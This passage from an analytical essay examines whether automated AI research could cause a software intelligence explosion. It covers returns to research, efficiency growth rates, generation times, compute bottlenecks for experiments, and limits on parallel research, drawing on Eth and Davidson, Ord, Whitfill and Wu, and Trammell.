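| Solving logical formulas (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming, a method of planning | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

They give most weight to image recognition, where the computing needed to train a system halved about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers in the field. Its 90 per cent interval for *r* runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the best data can't rule out a feedback loop that fades.

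The figure for algorithms in general is much rougher. The typical class of algorithm became 28 per cent more efficient each year on large problems. Eth and Davidson compare this with the numbers of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, which grew by roughly 7 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014. Most of those programmers weren't trying to improve algorithms, and Eth and Davidson advise treating the result especially cautiously.

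They then raise the estimates for two reasons. Better prompting and fine-tuning add to the gains from better training, and some research makes models more capable rather than cheaper. Each might double *r*, which gives a best guess of 1 to 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because in the past researchers had more chips to experiment with every year. These adjustments are judgements, and each is about as large as the gap between image recognition's 1.4 and the threshold.

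Growth differs greatly across the range of 0.5 to 2 for *r*. Eth and Davidson leave out the losses from working in parallel, so in their calculation each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last. If the first takes a month and *r* is 0.5, the next three take two, four and eight months, and efficiency grows only 8-fold in the first seven months. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71 per cent as long as the last, and efficiency in the equation grows without limit within three and a half months.

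A loop that fades can still improve software a lot. Eth and Davidson find that if *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They think this is perhaps similar to how much the best AI systems were improving each year when they wrote, including gains from extra chips.

They consider a first doubling of one or two months possible because full automation would greatly increase the research workforce. The increase needed depends on *λ*. To shorten the doubling time from six months to one, the laboratory needs 20 times as much research labour if *λ* is 0.6, and almost 90 times as much if it is 0.4. Losses from working in parallel also slow any later acceleration. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.4, *r* is 1.5 and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last. If *λ* is 0.3 and *β* is 0.2, *r* is still 1.5, but each doubling takes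 93 per cent as long as the last.

Another weakness of the historical data is that they mostly measure training efficiency, whereas the loop depends on how many instances the chips can run. Gundlach and his colleagues found that most of the training gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that save more compute in larger runs. On a fixed stock of chips, those gains would not keep growing in the same way. Eth and Davidson recognise that researchers may have found the easiest improvements at each new scale of hardware, and that a loop without new chips would not reach new scales.

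*r* must also fall eventually, because there is presumably some limit to what software can get out of a given chip, and close to that limit no amount of research would help much. Eth and Davidson see little reason to think the limit lies just above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Such systems will probably need far more computing to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient learning.

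Eth and Davidson's *r* differs from Ord's, which is 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both are above 1 when *λ* is greater than *β*, but with *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, Eth and Davidson's *r* is 1.5 and Ord's is 1.2.

### How fast efficiency is growing

An estimate of *r* depends directly on how fast efficiency has grown, and published estimates of that growth range from less than 3× to almost 60× a year.

Eth and Davidson assume that the efficiency of both training and running AI models doubles about every six months, which is a fourfold gain each year. They chose this figure as a compromise between two trends. The compute needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

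The most detailed recent data are on prices. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that price has fallen by 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

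Part of this fall doesn't come from software. If chips gave 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year and developers passed on the whole saving, other factors would still have to explain a fall of about 8.7× a year. Changes in profit margins explain some of that remainder. The price of a given score falls at a rate of 75× a year when a model first achieves it, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may be able to charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. Selling at a loss to win customers would also make prices fall faster than costs.

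The slower, later rate may be closer to true software progress. Without the contribution of better chips, 4.7× becomes about 3.2× a year, close to the 3× that Epoch AI assumes for training. The match could easily be a coincidence, because researchers may also have found the easiest savings by then.

Other estimates vary even more:

| What fell | Yearly factor |
|---|---|
| Training compute for a given level, language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8× |
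| Cost of a correct answer, AIME 2024 mathematics test | 3.2× |
| Price of a given score, average of five tests | 13× |
| Compute to catch up with an earlier level, median | 16× |
| Cost of a correct answer, MATH 500 mathematics test | 24.5× |
| Compute to catch up with an earlier level, weighted average | Nearly 60× |

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives both figures for correct answers in its survey of earlier work. The figures differ almost eightfold, although both tests are in mathematics. The survey also reports that token prices fell between 10- and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance.

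The two catch-up figures come from the essay *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. Without some influential models, the weighted average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. A developer catching up can copy the leader's methods, so these rates probably overstate how quickly a leader could improve its own software.

The loop depends on how quickly the leading developer can cut the compute it needs to run a model that does research. None of these estimates measures that directly, and *r* varies widely depending on which one we use. If research effort doubled every year, efficiency growth of 3× a year would imply an *r* of 1.6, and 60× would imply 5.9. If effort quadrupled every year, perhaps because the chips used for experiments count as effort too, 3× would imply only 0.8. So the same 3× growth can imply a loop that speeds up or one that fades, depending on how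 we measure research effort.

### How long each trip round the loop takes

When *r* is above 1 and the chips are fixed, efficiency in the equation reaches infinity at a definite date. In the example with *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings take a total of 46 months. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Most researchers treat the curve as accurate only until some limit takes over.

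Ord's own objection is that the equation assumes every improvement instantly helps to find the next one. In practice, AI researchers have to find, test and start using an improvement before they benefit from it, which can take months if it needs a new training run. He calls the length of one trip round the loop the *generation time*.

Eth and Davidson's paper-writing instances show the difference this makes. In the case that speeds up, the laboratory upgrades its software whenever the instances have written enough papers for another doubling, and the upgrades come closer and closer together. Suppose instead that it can upgrade only every two months, but then gets all the doublings the papers have earned:

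| Month | Instances, upgraded at each doubling | Instances, upgraded every two months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | Unlimited | 32 |
| 10 | | 128 |
| 12 | | 2,048 |

With a fixed generation time, growth is still faster than exponential. The number of instances doubles in the first two months and grows 16-fold in the last two. But it is finite at every date, because there are only so many upgrades before that date and each adds a finite amount. In Ord's analysis this holds however large each improvement is. Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold:

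- The generation times shrink quickly enough that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time.
- The improvements from all those trips add up to more than any finite amount.

Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, and so on, add up to two years. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. A loop with those times would never reach infinite efficiency in a finite time, even if each trip around it multiplied efficiency by an enormous factor.

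Doubling time can hide this distinction. In the right-hand column of the table, the doubling time falls from two months to about two weeks, while the generation time stays at two months. Ord therefore thinks people who see monthly growth rise from 10 to 20 and then 30 per cent would be wrong to infer that the curve will reach infinity at a finite date, since growth of that kind could continue for ever.

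Generation times may shrink as training becomes more efficient. Eth and Davidson argue that the need to retrain would probably delay acceleration rather than prevent it, because a laboratory can use some of its efficiency gains to finish training sooner. If training became 30 times as efficient, the laboratory could cut a two-month run to 20 days and still use ten times as much effective compute. The rule for the best length of a training run supports their argument. If chips don't change, the best length is about 1.4 times the doubling time of training efficiency, so when efficiency doubles every month, a run should last about six weeks.

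But some parts of the loop probably can't keep getting shorter. In Ord's examples, replacing the machines that print the finest chips takes decades, while an AI can rewrite the program that gives it its instructions in seconds. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An AI that keeps rewriting its own instructions soon runs out of useful changes if nobody retrains the underlying model. Ord expects generation times for the most important loops to stop falling at some point.

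If the shortest possible generation time is one week and each generation improves efficiency by 10 per cent, efficiency at that limit grows about 140-fold a year, far faster than today but at a steady exponential rate. Ord finds a sequence like this quite plausible: progress starts at the pace of human researchers, speeds up as AI shortens the generation time, then grows exponentially at machine speed until it approaches the limits of the technology and levels off.

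Infinity was never a realistic prediction, so Ord's result matters more for understanding what would stop growth from accelerating than for understanding how dramatic it could be. A 2,000-fold increase in a year would be hard for any institution to keep up with. Ord also warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

Ord's argument also weakens the evidence from past estimates of *r*. If research follows the standard equation, an *r* above 1 means growth will keep accelerating, because the equation has the same form at every level of efficiency. Without that assumption, we can't tell from a few years of measured returns whether growth will keep accelerating, since returns could fall later or the generation time could stop shrinking. Ord still counts high measured returns as evidence for an explosion, but he wants to know how those returns are changing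 and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the initial training on text and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

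## When research needs chips for experiments

The feedback loop in the previous section included only the chips that AI researchers run on, but they also need chips to test their ideas. If the stock of chips is fixed, a shortage of tests could hold back research no matter how many instances a laboratory runs.

### Why an idea needs a test

Researchers can seldom predict from theory whether a change to a model or its training will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it, and compare the two. Gundlach and his colleagues found that improvements can overlap, so researchers also have to test changes together. A method that helps a small model may not help a large one, so developers need to test a promising idea at a larger scale before risking a full training run on it.

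Experiments and instances use the same supply of chips. The laboratory with 1,200 chips uses 400 for experiments and 200 to run 100 instances. Suppose that those instances do all its research, so each has four experiment chips. If the laboratory moves 200 chips from experiments to inference, it has 200 instances with one experiment chip each. Better software lets the laboratory run more instances without taking chips from experiments, but each instance still gets a smaller share of the experiment chips. If each instance needed 10,000 times less compute, the original 200 inference chips could run a million instances, and each could use an experiment chip for about 35 seconds a day.

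According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They have no figure for the share itself and assume it is still low.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* warns that a model in which research labour alone drives progress will overstate the case for a self-sustaining loop if experiments also matter and don't get much cheaper. It also notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware let researchers explore more complex algorithms. The similar rates are suggestive, but the money and people going into both fields grew at the same time, which could also explain them.

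### A ceiling on the speed of research

Economists often describe two inputs that partly replace each other with a *constant elasticity of substitution* function. For AI research it is

***F* = (*aE*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)**

where *F* is research effort, *E* is experimental compute, *L* is research labour and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of compute. The number *ρ* is another way to write the elasticity of substitution σ, since *ρ* = (σ − 1)/σ. If we measure both inputs as multiples of today's level, *F* is 1 today.

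When *ρ* is negative, the inputs are complements. When it is 0, the formula becomes *E*^*a* × *L*^(1−*a*), and more of one input can always make up for less of the other, though each further cut in one requires a larger increase in the other. In the example with equal weights, moving 200 chips to inference halves *E* and doubles *L*. That leaves research effort unchanged if *ρ* is 0 and lowers it by 5 per cent if *ρ* is −0.2. Moving 300 chips would lower it by 31 per cent if *ρ* is −0.2.

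Now hold *E* at 1 and let *L* grow without limit. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero, so the labour term disappears and

***F* approaches *a*^(1/*ρ*)**

With equal weights and *ρ* at −0.2, which makes σ about 0.83, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. This is the "about 30" times today's pace in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note in which Tom Davidson examines the objection and rejects its stronger forms. The ceiling moves a great deal with *ρ*:

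| *ρ* | σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1 million | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 13 | 46 | 102 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson thinks *ρ* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and that differences within this range matter little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. They seem to matter sooner than that. In the table, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research 32 times as fast if *ρ* is 0, but only 10 times as fast if *ρ* is −0.2.

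The ceiling also depends heavily on *a*. Davidson uses equal weights because laboratories pay a lot for both top researchers and chips, so neither can be nearly useless at the margin. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), an essay for Epoch AI, puts compute's share of research spending at about two-thirds. With that weight and *ρ* at −0.2, the ceiling is 7.6 instead of 32.

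Research would not stay at the ceiling, because ideas keep getting harder to find. If *F* replaces the number of researchers in the feedback equation and then stops growing, each further gain in efficiency only makes the next one slower. The conditions for the loop to speed up on fixed chips, from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, are as follows in the notation used here:

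| Elasticity of substitution | The loop speeds up if |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | *λ* > *β* |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − *a*)*λ* > *β* |
| σ below 1 | *β* < 0 |

A negative *β* would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Progress would then accelerate even with a constant number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

The loop can fade even without a ceiling. With *λ* at 0.6, *β* at 0.4 and equal weights, it speeds up if *σ* is above 1. If *σ* is exactly 1, it fades, because the equal weights halve *λ* to 0.3, which is less than *β*. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, only a third of the usual returns remain. Ho and Whitfill find that this reduction brings all their estimates of *r* below 1. Their growth figures for OpenAI between 2022 and 2025 imply an *r* of about 0.96 before the reduction and 0.3 after it.

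### What laboratories buy when prices change

One way to estimate σ is to watch what laboratories buy as prices change. A laboratory that wants a given amount of research at the lowest cost will use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages:

**compute per researcher ∝ (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ**

When the price of compute halves, σ is above 1 if the laboratory more than doubles its compute per researcher, and below 1 if it less than doubles it.

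Whitfill and Wu applied this to OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each cover one company in one year. Staff numbers came from PitchBook, a business database, and count all employees, not only researchers. For wages, they used total staff spending from DeepMind's accounts for 2014 to 2023 and OpenAI's for 2016 to 2018, when it was a nonprofit. They filled the gaps with job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They estimated the price of compute by calculating how much computation a dollar bought at cloud rental rates for the chips each company was probably using.

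They had no direct data on research compute, so they added up the training compute of each laboratory's known models and took a third of the total, the ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Their method works even if that ratio is wrong, as long as it is the same for every laboratory and year.

In their basic model, σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. When the price of compute halved relative to wages, laboratories used about six times as much of it per employee, so they spent three times as much on it for each dollar of wages. That would make compute and labour strong substitutes, so a large number of AI researchers could make progress with few experiments.

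Their other model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. What matters is then how many such experiments a laboratory can run:

**frontier experiments = *x* × research compute ÷ training compute**

If researchers can learn what they need from a test a thousandth the size of a full run, *x* is 1,000. With the number of frontier experiments in place of raw compute, the estimate of σ is −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At σ = 0, extra researchers would add nothing unless the lab could also run more frontier experiments.

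A made-up example shows how the same purchases can lead to opposite answers. Suppose that compute halves in price, wages stay the same, and a laboratory uses six times as much research compute per employee. In the basic model, which counts raw compute, σ is about 2.6. Now suppose that the laboratory's largest training run grows eightfold over the same period. A test at 1 per cent of that size costs four times as much as before, and the laboratory can run three-quarters as many per employee, so σ in the frontier model is about 0.2. The laboratory's spending on compute rises in both models, in the basic model because it switches to a cheaper input and in the frontier model because it pays more for an input it can't do without.

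Whitfill and Wu don't settle on either model. The basic model has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer. The frontier model has a more serious weakness in its data. Because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute, the number of frontier experiments never changes, so the data can't show whether laboratories ran fewer as the cost rose. They warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps explain the almost perfect fit.

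The constant ratio is hard to reconcile with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The two figures may be based on different definitions of training. If the true ratio changed over the decade, both estimates of σ could be wrong.

The basic model's estimate is also less stable than it looks. It falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, with a standard error of 0.67, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They call the results of their checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, which would make the inputs complements. With equal weights, research could still go about 325 times as fast, so the bottleneck would be much weaker than the frontier model implies.

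Another problem is that wages and compute use may rise together for some other reason, such as researchers becoming more productive and able to use more chips. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages to predict what each laboratory had to pay, and got estimates of 2.77 and 0.13. They also treat all labour as equally good and have data from only four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

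### Small tests for large models

Davidson doubts that researchers need experiments near the frontier. They may be able to use tests that take an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute to predict what a method will do in a large run. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this means *x* would rise. A high but constant *x* doesn't change their estimate of σ or the conditions for acceleration, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

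Some methods are hard to judge from small experiments. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with scale, so a laboratory that had tested it at only one small size would have badly underestimated it. Testing at several small sizes reveals the trend, but a small error in the estimated trend becomes a large one when extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

Davidson also argues that the frontier model doesn't fit the past decade. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

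A reader of the forum version of Davidson's note, *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, replied that a single laboratory can keep up the number of tests by spending more. If a model costs $100 million to train instead of $1 million, the laboratory can still spend another $50 million on 500 tests at a thousandth of the size. Davidson thinks the largest runs now take a bigger share of a laboratory's compute than in 2015, but he isn't confident of this. If OpenAI's final runs took only a tenth of its research compute in 2024, the rest could have been enough for hundreds of tests at 1 per cent of their size. The past decade may therefore provide little evidence about what happens when laboratories can run few tests at frontier scale.

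### Better choice of tests

A large AI workforce could also get more out of each test by spending longer choosing ideas, designing experiments more carefully and stopping failures early. After discussing such possibilities with AI researchers, Davidson concluded that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and that even one below 30 is somewhat implausible.

He cites a survey that asked AI researchers how much faster AI would progress if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. With equal weights and *ρ* at −0.4, that would be above the ceiling even if no AI did better than the best people. But this is a guess by eight people, and Forethought's note grants that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

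Good choices still depend on results that take time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The usual equations leave out these delays, so they predict almost instant progress if the number of researchers jumps.

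Another reader on the forum said that judgement about which experiments to run comes from experience with recent ones and becomes outdated as the field changes. Davidson replied that AI researchers could pool their experience. If one advance takes 1,000 experiments, a human expert might see ten of them, while an AI could learn from all 1,000. This would help a laboratory choose its next experiment, but somebody would still have to run all 1,000.

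### When better software makes tests cheaper too

The ceiling depends on the assumption that the amount of experimentation is fixed. But Eth and Davidson point out that algorithmic improvements have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too. If software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory may be able to run twice as many instances and twice as many tests of a given kind on the same chips. Both inputs then double, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The loop speeds up whenever *λ* is greater than *β*, just as it would if research needed no experiments.

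This is the strongest reply to the objection, because it works even if compute and labour are perfect complements. But it fails if the tests researchers need must grow with frontier models. A laboratory can use an efficiency gain to train a better model, but testing ideas for that model at 1 per cent of its size takes as many chips as before. Whitfill and Wu note that efficiency gains cancel out of their formula for this reason.

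Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that the compute needed for a test that runs an existing model, or trains it for a fixed number of steps, falls in proportion to the compute needed to run instances. He expects the compute needed for tests that train a model from scratch to fall more slowly. Researchers would then have to shrink those tests relative to frontier runs, or rely mainly on tests that start from a trained model. He considers this a real concern, but not one that would stop progress for many orders of magnitude. It matters less if laboratories use better software to make their AI researchers smarter rather than to run more of them.

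If instances become ten times cheaper to run and tests three times cheaper, research effort rises 5.3-fold, assuming equal weights and *ρ* at −0.2. It would rise 2.8-fold if tests got no cheaper and tenfold if they also became ten times cheaper. When σ is below 1, the input that improves more slowly determines the long-run growth rate of research effort. If the efficiency of tests grows as *A*^*s*, where *A* is the efficiency of running instances and *s* is below 1, the loop keeps speeding up only if *sλ* is greater than *β*. With *λ* at 0.6 and *β* at 0.4, *s* has to be above two-thirds. In the example *s* is about 0.48, so the loop would eventually slow down, but nobody seems to have measured *s* in practice.

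### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI's researchers, in a passage quoted by Forethought, said they knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and ideas complement each other, so they looked to other industries. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. On that basis, Epoch AI's researchers expected a software-only acceleration to die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson could not reproduce this figure exactly, but he calculates a ceiling of about 6, and the economic estimates he had heard of give ceilings from 2 to about 100.

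He distrusts these figures for several reasons. The studies behind them often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changes only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour many thousands of times. Researchers who are short of chips can also run smaller experiments, and factories have no equivalent option. Most of the studies measure effects within a year or so, and σ tends to be higher over longer periods. Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because firms eventually invent ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in weeks.

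But on Jones's account, reorganisation raises σ only to 1. The loop can still fade at that value if compute has a large enough weight, as Ho and Whitfill's figures show. And if discovering the new way of working takes experiments, fast thinking alone won't bring it about in weeks.

The history of AI is stronger evidence against a low σ, at least when we measure raw compute. A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while labour had grown by three or four. If the two inputs had started in balance with equal weights, and *ρ* were −0.4, researchers would now be so scarce relative to chips that doubling the chips would speed up research by less than 2 per cent. Laboratories would be unlikely to pay billions of dollars for so small a gain.

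Another reader objected that compute also became vastly cheaper relative to wages, so laboratories would have bought much more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. The fall in price explains the purchases, but not why extra chips still seem so valuable. Davidson found the historical argument compelling and moved further towards thinking *ρ* is above −0.2. He thinks the argument is weaker against the frontier model, because the number of near-frontier experiments has changed much less than raw compute.

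He also argues that a laboratory needs only one way to improve AI without waiting for large experiments, such as better tools around an existing model or better training data. Some of these methods may offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 per cent efficiency, research can at most double that efficiency.

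Overall, Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in less than a year. He describes the numbers as very tentative.

### An experiment that would measure σ

A laboratory could measure σ directly by randomly varying how much labour and experimental compute its research teams get and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but expect it to be expensive. Using AI instances in place of some human researchers could lower the cost. Asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper still.

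The question about doubling both is useful because effort then doubles whatever σ is, so any shortfall in progress shows how much the teams lose by working in parallel. But doubling one input would reveal very little about σ. With equal weights, research effort would change as follows:

| *ρ* | Labour doubled | Labour × 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 |
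| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 |

A survey of managers couldn't distinguish 1.40 from 1.38, and a trial with a few dozen teams probably couldn't either. The amounts of labour or compute would have to differ by a factor of 100 or so. A laboratory could achieve this by cutting compute instead of hiring. Teams with their usual staff and 1 per cent of their usual experimental compute would keep 10 per cent of their research effort if *ρ* is 0, but only 4 per cent if it is −0.4. The trial should last long enough for the teams to change how they work, since σ may rise once they do.

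To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two models, the laboratory would also have to vary the size of the AI model the teams are trying to improve. If a team needs ten times the compute to make the same progress on an AI model that takes ten times as much compute to train, frontier experiments are the right measure. If it needs no more compute than before, raw compute is the better measure.

The laboratory would then have to check whether the teams' discoveries work at full scale. Ho and Whitfill, who also call for random compute budgets, point out that the check requires a frontier training run, so very few organisations could do it. Whitfill and Wu plan their own randomised trials to estimate σ.

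## Why more instances do not replace better ones

A laboratory with all the chips it wants for experiments may still gain little by running more instances of a model. Making many attempts can solve some problems, but others need a model that can do something the current one can't.

### When repeated attempts work

Suppose that one instance has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, and that a reliable checker recognises a correct solution when it sees one. For a computer program, the checker might be a set of automatic tests. If 50 instances try independently, the chance that they all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, so the laboratory has a 92 per cent chance of getting a solution. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *k* is the number of attempts, then

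**chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 1,000 attempts | Attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Nearly 100% | 45 |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Nearly 100% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 63% | 2,302 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

A model that succeeds a tenth as often needs about ten times as many attempts, so a laboratory with enough chips can make up for a weaker model as long as that model has some chance of succeeding on each attempt.

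Running attempts in parallel saves time but wastes some work. A laboratory that tries one at a time can stop at the first success, which takes 20 attempts on average if each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding. If it runs batches of 50, it needs an average of about 1.1 rounds, but 54 attempts. Scherer (1966) studied this trade-off in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, for projects with many possible approaches, each with a low chance of success.

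Few research questions come with a perfect checker. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution but also 10 per cent of the wrong ones. If 5 per cent of 1,000 attempts are correct, it accepts 50 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones, so only about a third of the accepted solutions are correct. Running more instances produces more accepted solutions but doesn't raise the share that are correct. If only 0.1 per cent of attempts are correct, the same checker accepts about 100 wrong solutions for each correct one, so harder problems need a stricter checker.

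Two participants interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said the bottleneck in coming up with research ideas was judging them. AI systems can easily generate many ideas, they reasoned, but have more trouble telling the good ones from the bad. Another participant expected human time to stop being a major constraint once models could evaluate and rank their own answers.

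A checker is most useful when it can judge each step. If a project has ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of going right, all ten go right about once in a thousand attempts. A laboratory that can check only the finished project therefore needs about 2,360 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. If it can check each step before starting the next, it needs two tries per step on average, or 20 in all.

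The formula also requires the attempts to be independent. Instances of one model have the same weights, so they tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts because it can solve a tenth of the problems half the time and the rest never. With 50 attempts at each problem, it solves nearly all of that tenth, so its success rate is 10 per cent instead of the 92 per cent given by the formula.

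### What parallel work loses

Most research is harder to divide than 50 attempts at one problem. The parallelisation exponent λ accounts for this in the feedback loop. If λ is 0.6, a thousand times as many researchers make progress 63 times as fast, and if it is 0.4, only 16 times as fast. A thousandfold increase is conceivable. Leading AI developers now employ thousands of researchers, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, one such developer's current chips could do the work of at least millions of top researchers.

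Some of the loss comes from duplication. If 1,000 researchers each pick one of 1,000 equally promising ideas at random, they test only about 632 different ideas. If 10,000 researchers do the same, they test practically all 1,000 ideas, but each one ten times on average.

A shared plan prevents most duplication, but it takes work to maintain, and researchers still have to learn from each other's results. A hundred researchers form 4,950 pairs and a million form about 500 billion, so a million researchers can't all keep up with each other directly.

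Other steps have to be done one after another. If a tenth of a project consists of such steps and the rest divides perfectly, 100 researchers finish it 9.2 times as fast as one, and no number of researchers can finish it more than ten times as fast. This limit is known as *Amdahl's law*, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs with extra processors.

The usual research equation keeps λ constant however many researchers there are, which implies that enough of them could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, calls this implausible for much the same reason as Ho and Whitfill. Research takes successive rounds of work, so no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes.

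Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelisation technology, meaning whatever allows researchers to divide work, coordinate it and put the results together. In the notation of the feedback loop, if *L* is the number of researchers and *P* is the number that this technology can use productively, then

**effective number of researchers = the smaller of *L* and *P***

He distinguishes three cases. If *P* grows at least as fast as *L*, the usual result holds. If *P* grows more slowly than *L* but faster than the technological frontier, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If *P* grows just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

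Trammell doesn't estimate how fast *P* grows, but the feedback equation can illustrate how much it matters. Suppose that *P* grows as *A*^*φ*, where *A* is the efficiency of running models, and that *P* limits research from the start. With λ at 0.6, β at 0.4 and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months:

| *φ* | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a 64-fold gain |
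|---|---|---|
| 1 (no extra limit) | 87% | 26 months |
| 0.8 | 95% | 31 months |
| 2/3 | 100% | 36 months |
| 0.5 | 107% | 43 months |

The limit matters little at first but a great deal later. Without it, efficiency in the equation becomes infinite after 46 months. If *φ* is two-thirds, efficiency has grown about 200-fold by then.

This weakens the argument for acceleration that relies on past returns to software research, *r*. The loop fades in Trammell's model too if *r* is below 1, but if *r* is above 1, we still need to know how quickly *P* can grow, which he says researchers have barely studied.

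AI systems that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers. New instances can start with the same weights and knowledge of a project, and they can share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell expects this to allow a large one-time jump in the number of researchers who can work together. He cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, as an example of parallelisation technology. But he points out that instances of the same model have highly correlated biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He thinks developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

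*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that hundreds of thousands or millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect. By its calculation, if effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers for the same cost after little more than a year. This is compatible with Trammell's view, since he expects automation to speed up innovation greatly and doubts only that the speed would keep rising.

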